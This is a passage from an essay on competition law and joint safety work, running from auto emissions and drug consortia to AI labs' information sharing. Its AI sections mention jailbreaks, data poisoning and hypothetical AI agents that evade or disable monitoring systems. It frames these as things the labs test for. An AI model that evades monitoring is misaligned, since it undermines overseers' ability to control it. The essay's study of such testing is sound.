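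The decree banned agreements to delay equipment and made the companies license their pooled patents free of charge to anyone developing it. For ten years, it also barred them from exchanging confidential information about applied research and from filing joint statements with regulators about whether they could meet a standard. The information ban did not cover basic research on emissions, test methods, or the testing of advanced prototypes. The decree did not use the word "precompetitive", but drug companies draw a similar line when they share disease biology and laboratory tests.

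The government's reasoning is relevant to any joint work on safety. The government argued that most buyers would not pay more for a car that polluted less, so a company's reward for a better device had to come through regulation. A company with a breakthrough could persuade regulators to tighten the standard, then sell licences to competitors that could not meet it. But if the companies shared their progress, the government argued, each could slow down to the pace of the industry "laggard", and together they could tell regulators that nothing better was possible. The Ninth Circuit took no position on this theory.

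It probably applies less strongly to drugs, because a company can lose a lot of money if its medicine injures people. But companies in a consortium could still agree, openly or not, that no one needs to do more than the test regulators accept.

### How the decree ended

In 1978 the government asked to extend the two ten-year bans. The judge first agreed, then changed his mind in 1979, partly because the energy crisis had made cooperation on efficient engines more important. The appeals court told him to reconsider, starting with what the parties had meant by the decree's extension clause.

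The Justice Department then agreed with the companies to let the bans lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and in November 1981 the judge set the agreement aside because the department had not publicly explained the change or invited comments. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) reproduces his order.

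The final version, *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), dropped the ban on exchanging information and expressly permitted lawful joint research. For another five years, it barred the companies from agreeing to delay equipment or to stop one another from giving regulators their own statements.

Lawsuits by people harmed by the pollution failed. Twenty-two states, along with other localities and individuals, sued to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars already sold and repay owners who had fitted their own. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) reports that an appeal court upheld the dismissal of these suits, partly because the plaintiffs conceded that the harm was environmental and not economic in the antitrust sense. In an earlier ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*,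 the trial court noted that they were not trying to prove any specific delay either, so the cases did not establish whether cleaner cars arrived later, or by how much. Patients harmed by slow safety research might have similar trouble in court, so a consortium can't rely on private lawsuits to expose its mistakes.

### Diesel cars in Europe

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The technology injects a fluid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. The companies' engineers had met regularly to develop it, which was lawful. But between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank and how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged estimates of how much fluid cars would use.

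Those details can limit how clean a car is. Suppose a car meets the legal standard with one litre of fluid per 1,000 kilometres, but could clean its exhaust more thoroughly with 1.5 litres. A 16-litre tank would last 16,000 kilometres at the lower rate but only about 10,700 at the higher one. If the companies have agreed on a 16-litre tank and a 16,000-kilometre range, none of them can use the higher rate without breaking the agreement.

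According to the Commission, as reported by EUbusiness, the companies had "removed the uncertainty" about whether any of them would do better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, so it did not need to show that any car polluted more as a result.

Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* reports that Volkswagen had to pay €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Both figures include a 20% reduction because this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the conduct. The Commission had also accused the companies of colluding over particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge for lack of evidence.

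Volkswagen told WhichCar that the companies never acted on the talks, and that its tanks and ranges were two to three times larger than those discussed. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that its tanks were well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. If so, drivers may have lost little, though a larger tank does not prove that a car cleaned its exhaust better, because the company could have used the extra fluid to make refills less frequent. Volkswagen was considering an appeal, but there seems to have been no court ruling on the decision.

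The Commission's competition staff also sent the companies a letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), listing eight related forms of cooperation that they saw no reason to pursue. It does not bind the Commission, but it is unusually specific about where technical cooperation becomes collusion:

| Subject | View | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tank size and refill range | Illegal | Could limit cleaning beyond the legal standard |
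| Shape of the tank's filler neck | No objection | Drivers can use any bottle or pump |
| Quality requirements for parts | No objection | They are minimums, and each company can demand more |
| Software for dosing the fluid | No objection | Each company sets it up separately for each model |
| Joint work on one type of system | No objection | Each company can still develop others |
| Building up the supply of fluid | No objection | Companies share demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
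| Common position on future laws | No objection | Companies must not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market |

By the same reasoning, drug companies could agree that every new compound should at least pass a shared liver test, but they could not agree to do no further testing.

### Avastin and Lucentis

The case about medicines involved the drug companies Roche and Novartis, not a research consortium. Roche sells the cancer drug Avastin in Europe. Doctors also injected small doses of it into the eye to treat a disease that destroys central vision, a use regulators had not approved. Novartis sold Lucentis, which was approved for that disease. Italy's competition authority put the price of an injection at about €900 for Lucentis and no more than €81 for Avastin. Roche's subsidiary Genentech had developed both drugs and licensed Lucentis to Novartis, so Roche also earned money when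 doctors chose Lucentis.

In 2014 the Italian competition authority found that Novartis and Roche had agreed to exaggerate the risks of using Avastin in the eye. It fined Novartis €92 million and Roche €90.5 million. They appealed, and an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the law. In January 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that competitors restrict competition by object if, during scientific uncertainty, they agree to spread misleading information about a drug's side effects to reduce competition from that drug. The licence between the companies did not excuse them. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines in July 2019.

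The ruling shows that a joint statement about safety can itself be a violation, though companies can still report a real danger, as the law requires. A consortium like iSAEC, which studies reactions to drugs already on sale, should publish the evidence behind any warning and let members disagree publicly.

### Six warning signs

A consortium's independent antitrust counsel can look for these problems in records that mostly exist already:

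| Warning sign | Record that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A shared method becomes a ceiling on effort | Each company's test plans before and after it adopted the method | State in writing that the method is a minimum |
| Members learn who has stopped a programme | Minutes, messages and gaps in the data each company sends | Route data through an independent manager, and keep anyone who heard the news out of related decisions |
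| The group refuses access to outsiders | Applications, refusals and licence requests, with reasons | Publish the criteria and let an outsider hear appeals |
| The scope widens without review | Agendas and data requests, compared with the scope clause | Stop the new work until members approve an amendment |
| The same people run joint and rival projects | Attendance lists, compared with people's current jobs | Send someone else, or have them miss that discussion |
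| Members agree what to say about a risk | Drafts of joint statements and comments on them | Let each company send regulators its own view |

Counsel should collect the test plans from each company separately. Suppose five of eight companies used to run a second, more expensive liver test, and all five stopped within two years of the shared test's arrival. The shared test may have made the second one unnecessary. Counsel should ask each company why it stopped and whether it has results to support the decision. If several reply that they understood nobody else would run the second test, the consortium has a serious problem.

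A consortium can have innocent reasons for refusing an applicant, who may have no useful data or may reject the confidentiality rules. Refusals are more worrying if most of the rejected companies compete directly with members.

Pooling patents is a poor warning sign on its own, because both the car makers and SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, did it. The Institute of Medicine describes how SEMATECH let participants patent innovations only if they shared them with all members free of charge. The 1969 decree specifically banned cross-licences that covered patents the car makers had yet to acquire. A company that must give its competitors every future invention has less reason to invent, so a consortium should limit free licences to inventions from the project.

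Changes of scope are easy to miss because the new subject can be close to the old one. In the diesel case, engineers could lawfully agree on the shape of the AdBlue tank's opening but not on the tank's size. A reviewer who checked only that both items concerned AdBlue would have approved both. For each new item, counsel should ask whether it makes members' products work together or limits how good those products can be.

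The check on people needs repeating at least every year. A toxicologist may have no competing work when she joins a project but later be promoted to lead her company's liver programme, and the attendance list would not show the change.

None of these checks will reveal a conversation that nobody wrote down. Scientists therefore need a confidential way to report concerns to counsel, and each company should know that it can go to an authority without asking the others. Daimler's immunity shows that doing so can be valuable, although Wolters Kluwer notes that immunity gives only limited protection against claims for damages.

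### When caution blocks lawful work

Lawyers can also stop research that would have been legal. Contreras and Vertinsky quote the Institute of Medicine's report on its February 2010 workshop, listing antitrust law, privacy and conflicts of interest among the concerns that "can inhibit" precompetitive collaboration. The report is evidence that people in the industry saw a problem, but it does not show how many projects they abandoned.

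The other evidence from drug research is indirect. The adiponectin team struggled to satisfy several companies' lawyers, and long contracts put some academics off the European Lead Factory. But both problems involved legal terms in general rather than antitrust law in particular, and both projects went ahead. There seems to be no public example of a drug safety project that lawyers stopped only because of antitrust law.

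The American car case shows how a legal restriction can hinder useful work. In 1979 the judge accepted the car makers' argument that they could not join President Carter's research programme on clean, efficient engines without exchanging information that the decree prohibited. The companies had an interest in arguing this because they wanted the ban to end. The Justice Department had also approved an agreement for General Motors to give Chrysler two prototype emission systems, so companies could sometimes get permission. The case also involved a court order, while most drug consortia face only the general law.

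Unclear law probably makes lawyers more cautious. Volkswagen complained that the Commission should have issued clearer guidance on technical cooperation before imposing fines. The companies should have recognised that an agreement on tank size was risky, but a lawyer who read only about the fines might also have told engineers not to discuss the filler neck. The Commission's letter was therefore useful, though it came almost seven years after the conduct ended.

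Projects that lawyers block leave even less evidence than illegal ones, because no victim complains and no authority investigates. Counsel should record each refusal, the rule behind it, how long the answer took, and whether a narrower version of the project went ahead. Once a year, a scientist from outside the companies could review the refusals that left a safety question unanswered. Without these checks, counsel has little reason to take risks, since a lawyer may be blamed for approving an illegal exchange but will probably never hear about an injury that a blocked project could have prevented.

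## Which practices AI labs could adopt

AI companies, like the car makers, complain that unclear competition law discourages useful technical cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators to explain how far rivals could coordinate on safety. The companies have started to share some information anyway, under rules that partly resemble those of the drug consortia.

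### What AI labs share now

Most of the sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit for companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time. In May 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the member companies had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

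- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from).
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, and who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

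The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including threat detection, safety research and model evaluations. The Biomarkers Consortium similarly lets project members use one another's existing data only for the project. However, one of the forum's permitted uses is safer model development, which includes creating artificial training data to correct known safety gaps, so shared information can end up in products members sell.

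The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum says this improved members' safety and security but gives no figures. The agreement itself does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it bans discussion of prices or release dates.

"Capabilities of concern" is the riskiest category. If a lab tells its rivals that its next model can find software flaws that no current model can, the rivals get a useful warning, but they also learn about the lab's pipeline. The limits on use don't solve this, because a rival can't forget the news when it plans its own next release.

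ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. They had reason to be careful, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards but may also be a cheaper competitor. Companies can probably exchange technical signs of copying, but each should decide alone which customers to cut off, because a joint decision could amount to a boycott.

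In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly, each running its own internal safety tests on the other's released models and publishing the findings. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain why they left out unreleased models. ICLE repeats this suggestion but adds no evidence. The companies may instead have wanted to keep their next models secret.

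### Requests for guidance and exemptions

Some current proposals would protect companies that share information about risks. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs sharing threat information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. No such exemption seems to have become law.

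The usual model for these proposals is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets private companies exchange signs of a cyberattack and ways to defend against it without breaking antitrust law, as long as they do so for cybersecurity. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would cover "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce the risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

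Felstead thinks the draft has considerable merit, but its wording is broader than the cybersecurity law's. Nearly any fact about a powerful model, including its release date, could relate to a risk. A better exemption would list the kinds of information it covers and expressly exclude prices and product plans.

CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked the US agencies for a still broader safe harbour that would cover "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Companies compete to make their models more accurate, so this safe harbour would extend to ordinary product quality. ICLE wants a safe harbour for research ventures with up to 25% of the market. This threshold would probably not help the leading labs, as Felstead points out about the old 20% limit.

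The AI companies' request for permission to slow down together goes much further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The companies have since faced criticism from several directions:

- The Trump administration called their bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360, meaning an attempt to protect their lead.
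- The FTC's chairman doubted their sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".
- One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

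Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, and public calls for a slowdown do not show that companies agreed on one. But the report appeared only nine days after Amodei's essay, so labs should expect private lawsuits even if the government approves of their plans.

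### Where the legal risks lie

Felstead thinks most joint safety work, such as testing one another's models and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. The companies may still avoid this work, because an investigation would be expensive and embarrassing even if it cleared them.

He gives examples of agreements that would be much harder to defend. If two labs promised not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that they could afford more safety research, that would be price fixing, whatever they did with the money. If one lab agreed to serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work, that would be market division. But the labs could safely divide up the writing of tests, with one preparing a cybersecurity test and the other a biology test, if both stayed free to write their own tests and sell to anyone.

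Exchanges of information are harder to judge. Felstead's examples of sensitive facts are release dates and pricing plans, which safety researchers rarely need. But he notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor work out such facts. A researcher who tests a nearly finished model can see how good it is and guess that its owner will release it soon.

US labs can reduce their antitrust risk under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on testing methods and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But its guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment applies to companies that make or carry out a contract, so informal cooperation between researchers may not qualify. Labs should therefore sign a short agreement before they start working together.

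### The drug consortia's safeguards

In *Pre-competitive Collaboration in Pharma*, Gastfriend and Lee (2015) surveyed eight drug research collaborations for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They concluded that AI safety research could be "a public good for the industry" and that companies would have selfish reasons to share its cost. They preferred to keep patents out of this research but thought a consortium could own any patents and license them to members. They also listed antitrust among the difficulties.

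Gastfriend and Lee did not examine how well each safeguard would transfer to AI. Contreras and Vertinsky recommend a set of safeguards for drug consortia, and seven of them make a useful checklist:

| Safeguard | AI equivalent | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | A list of tests and incident types for each project | A ban on sensitive topics that overrides the list | Direct use |
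| Limited duration | Projects of six to twelve months | A standing agreement, so that each project can start quickly | Use with changes |
| Open entry | Membership for any developer that meets security rules | Published rules and an outsider to hear appeals | Use with changes |
| Independent leadership | A board on which outsiders can block a project | Technical experts with no stake in the members | Use with changes |
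| Independent counsel | An antitrust lawyer who reviews agendas and results | A technical adviser | Direct use |
| Separation of staff | Safety researchers who stay out of product decisions | Enough specialists to divide the work | Poor fit |
| Public results | Published methods and findings | Secret test questions and time to repair flaws | Use with changes |

**Narrow scope.** Contreras and Vertinsky advise companies to collaborate where they are not actively competing and where no company could achieve the result alone. Tests that find problems fit this description better than finished safeguards. A bank might pay more for a model that resists attack, so labs have a commercial reason to build better safeguards than their rivals. Labs can share a test of how often safeguards fail without agreeing on how good the safeguards should be.

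**Limited duration.** Most of the drug consortia that Contreras and Vertinsky reviewed worked in phases of no more than five years. That is too long for AI, since a test may become too easy for new models within months. Information about a particular model also stops being sensitive sooner than information about a drug compound. The illustrative liver clause made companies wait three years before sharing results on abandoned compounds, but a few months might be enough for a model that its owner has replaced. Training methods may stay sensitive longer because a lab may reuse them in its next model.

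**Open entry.** Contreras and Vertinsky want consortia to admit any company with relevant expertise, and to let members leave easily. The Frontier Model Forum restricted its agreement to members at first but plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. It can't admit everyone, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to criminals. But security rules can be an excuse to exclude competitors. SpaceXAI was not on the forum's list of members in May 2026. If a company like that applied and was refused, the forum should have to give a reason that an outsider could check.

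**Independent leadership.** The forum's accounts of its agreement mention the members' experts and lawyers, but no outside body that approves the scope. Contreras and Vertinsky recommend a balanced board and think government participants can help monitor competitors. They cite a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that had packed a standards group with voters who shared its interest in restricting competition. Labs that write joint safety standards could face the same accusation if smaller developers have no vote. Independent experts may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the labs or own shares in them. A consortium should at least require board members to disclose such ties and abstain from the relevant votes.

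**Independent counsel.** Labs can directly copy the consortia's use of an independent lawyer, and the cost would be small compared with what they spend on a new model. The lawyer will need technical help, because they may not recognize that a test score is too high for any released model and so reveals information about an unreleased one.

**Separation of staff.** Even drug companies find it difficult to keep people who work on competing products out of joint research. In an AI lab it may be nearly impossible, because the people who test a model for dangerous behaviour also advise on whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum deliberately brings together the teams that build safeguards, since they can use the information. Labs could let their researchers discuss methods while an outside evaluator holds the sensitive results, rather than ban those researchers from meetings.

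**Public results.** A consortium should publish its methods and some sample questions but keep the rest secret, because publishing everything could be dangerous or spoil a test. The forum says some of its tools are too sensitive to release because they could help people cause harm. Publishing a kidney test doesn't change how rats respond to it, but a developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then look safer than it is. The consortium should also give developers time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

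Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a standing procedure for sharing incidents, much as Rx-360 asked the FTC's staff about shared audits. Felstead wrote in 2025 that no lab had yet requested such a review, and suggested that labs might fear an inconclusive answer. Federated training, another drug industry practice, could help labs build a shared detector of misuse without showing one another their users' conversations, though they would first have to agree on what counts as misuse.

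### An illustrative clause for joint safety evaluation

The following illustrative clause concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. Labs use monitoring systems to watch what these agents do. The clause does not come from a real agreement, and lawyers would need to adapt it.

> 1. The project will develop tests of whether AI agents evade monitoring.
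> 2. For this purpose, members may share test methods, scoring rules, results for released models, and reports of incidents in which a released model evaded monitoring. They may share other information only after a written amendment.
> 3. An independent evaluator may test an unreleased model under a separate contract with its owner. The evaluator may tell the other members whether a test method works, but not whose models it tested, when, or how well they performed.
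> 4. Members may not disclose prices, costs, release dates, computing plans, training recipes, or the abilities of unreleased models. This rule overrides rule 2.
> 5. If the evaluator finds an urgent danger, it will tell the model's owner and a government contact the members named in advance. It may warn other members about the type of danger, but must leave out anything rule 4 forbids.
> 6. Members will publish the methods and combined results within six months. They may withhold some test questions and any details that would help an attacker.
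> 7. Each member decides alone whether and when to train, release or withdraw a model. Members may run other tests and report incidents to the authorities. Telling other members about an incident does not replace any legal duty to report it.
> 8. The project ends after twelve months unless the members renew it after an outside review.

Computing plans include how many chips a lab will buy and when its data centres will open. A training recipe is the data, settings and sequence of steps that produce a model. A competitor can use either to work out how strong a lab's next model will be and roughly when it will arrive.

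Rule 7 deals with a conflict between sharing information within the group and reporting it to regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. This worry is reasonable for near misses and minor faults, which most reporting laws would not cover anyway. But a lab should not be able to withhold a serious incident from regulators by treating it as confidential to the group.

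#### A safety technique that also improves the model

Suppose Lab A changes how it trains its agents, and the agents then evade monitoring half as often. They also program better, because they check their work more carefully. Researchers at the other labs ask how Lab A did it.

Rule 4 forbids A to tell the other members, because the answer is a training recipe. The members could amend the rule, but sharing the technique only within the group would give them a commercial advantage over all other developers. It would also weaken A's reason to invest in the next improvement. A could instead publish the technique or offer it to all developers on the same terms. That would benefit outsiders too, but A would still lose its lead.

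A may prefer to keep the technique secret, and the clause can't prevent that. Other labs' agents will then go on evading monitoring more often than they would if those labs had the technique. A consortium could reduce this harm by paying for techniques that it will make public. Prizes for safety research, which Gastfriend and Lee recommended, could serve this purpose. The members should not agree to require everyone to use A's method, because that would discourage the search for a better one.

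Some cases will be less clear. If A's researchers say only that "a change in training helped", they reveal little, but follow-up questions could soon lead them to disclose the training recipe. Counsel and an independent technical reviewer should decide beforehand how much A can say. They could ask whether the other labs need the detail to run the shared test, which in this case the labs don't.

#### Results that reveal an unreleased model

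Suppose the evaluator tests an unreleased model from Lab B, and the model completes a task that no public model can complete and hides its actions from the monitoring system. If the evaluator put this result in a shared table, the other labs would learn that Lab B had a much stronger model. They might rush their own releases or drop a product that Lab B's model would beat.

Leaving out B's name may not hide its identity, because perhaps only two labs could have built such a model. The date of the test could also identify B if labs usually request one shortly before a release. The evaluator should therefore offer tests on a fixed schedule and report on methods only after it has tested several models.

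The result may still be urgent, since other labs could be about to release models with the same fault. Under rule 5 the evaluator tells B and the government contact at once. It can then advise all members to check their monitoring systems for a particular weakness, without explaining how it was found. Some members may guess that an unreleased model was involved. That leak is acceptable if the danger is serious, but the evaluator should consult counsel and record why it gave the warning.

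Under the Frontier Model Forum's published categories, B might be able to report the same ability directly to its rivals as a capability of concern. The forum should state whether this category includes unreleased models. If it does, the reports should go through someone who can remove the owner's name and any hint of a release date.

### Why an agreement to delay a release is different

None of these safeguards would make it legally safe for labs to agree to delay a model. Such an agreement restricts the supply of their products, whereas labs that share a test still decide separately what to sell and when. US courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as per se illegal, so the labs might never get to argue that the delay had benefits. Because the agreement is itself the offence, labs could break the law even if they later released their models on time.

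Felstead examines a scheme for pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop working on it and on similar models. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause similar work too. They would all resume only after meeting certain safety conditions. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, with very different legal risks:

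| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little antitrust concern |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when a member's model fails | Considerable risk of per se treatment |
| Shared auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor that it will pause if any lab's model fails | May work like an output limit, with some argument for the rule of reason |
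| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | No violation |

Suppose Lab A warns Labs B and C at a meeting that agents like theirs can disable a common monitoring system. B studies the warning and postpones its own release, which is probably lawful because B acted alone. But if the three labs agree at the meeting that nobody will release an agent before June, they have made the kind of agreement that antitrust law prohibits. It would also look suspicious if all three separately announced delays the next day, so each lab should keep records that show when and why it made its decision.

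Labs might argue for an exception to the per se rule. The Supreme Court declined to apply the rule in a 1984 case about college sports because teams can't offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. AI companies would struggle to make this argument, since they already sell models without a joint agreement on pauses. A shared auditor with objective tests would strengthen their case, but Felstead is cautious even about that argument.

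OpenAI's charter includes a promise by one company that could easily become an agreement between companies. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, which the charter defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks the result might be an illegal agreement to limit output. The charter is too vague to tell when this would happen.

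He thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available. He proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow time-limited, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. Another possible route is the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval and gives them a legal defence if someone sues.

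A legal requirement to pause seems better than a private agreement with an antitrust exemption. It would remove the antitrust problem, and someone other than the companies would decide when the pause should end. The companies furthest ahead may gain from a pause that stops others from catching up, so they should not set its terms. Congress may act too slowly to deal with a sudden danger, which is the best argument for giving an agency emergency powers in advance. Until then, labs can share the warning but must decide separately what to do about it. They should also avoid agreeing to limit how safe their products will be, as diesel car makers agreed to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust.

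### What drug consortia had that AI labs may lack

The FDA's acceptance of shared tests gave drug companies a reason to join consortia. AI labs have less to gain from a shared test if no authority will promise to accept the results. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But this general duty is less useful to a consortium than a regulator's decision that a particular test is good enough.

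The drug companies could also check a new test against a method they already trusted. If a protein appeared in a rat's urine, a pathologist could check the kidney for damage under a microscope. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to find out whether a model would deceive its users in a situation that nobody has tested. Two labs may get different results because one model is safer, or because they asked their questions differently. The adiponectin team had similar trouble combining results from different tests, even though it was measuring a known hormone. The first joint projects in AI should therefore focus on making tests comparable, before anyone uses the scores to rank models.

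Joint work is in one respect easier for AI labs than for drug companies, because a lab can quickly run thousands of tests on a rival's released model without asking for secret data. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic depended on this. A toxicologist can buy a competitor's marketed drug but still needs animals, laboratory space and weeks or months to study it.

AI labs have less time to negotiate than drug companies do. Drug consortia could take 18 months or more to start because a new drug takes many years to develop. The Frontier Model Forum was given the task of setting up information sharing in July 2023 and announced the agreement 20 months later, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Now that the forum has a standing agreement, it could add a short scope clause for each new test instead of renegotiating everything. Its lawyers would need to answer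 routine questions within days, because a lab that has to wait a month may release its model before it gets the answer.
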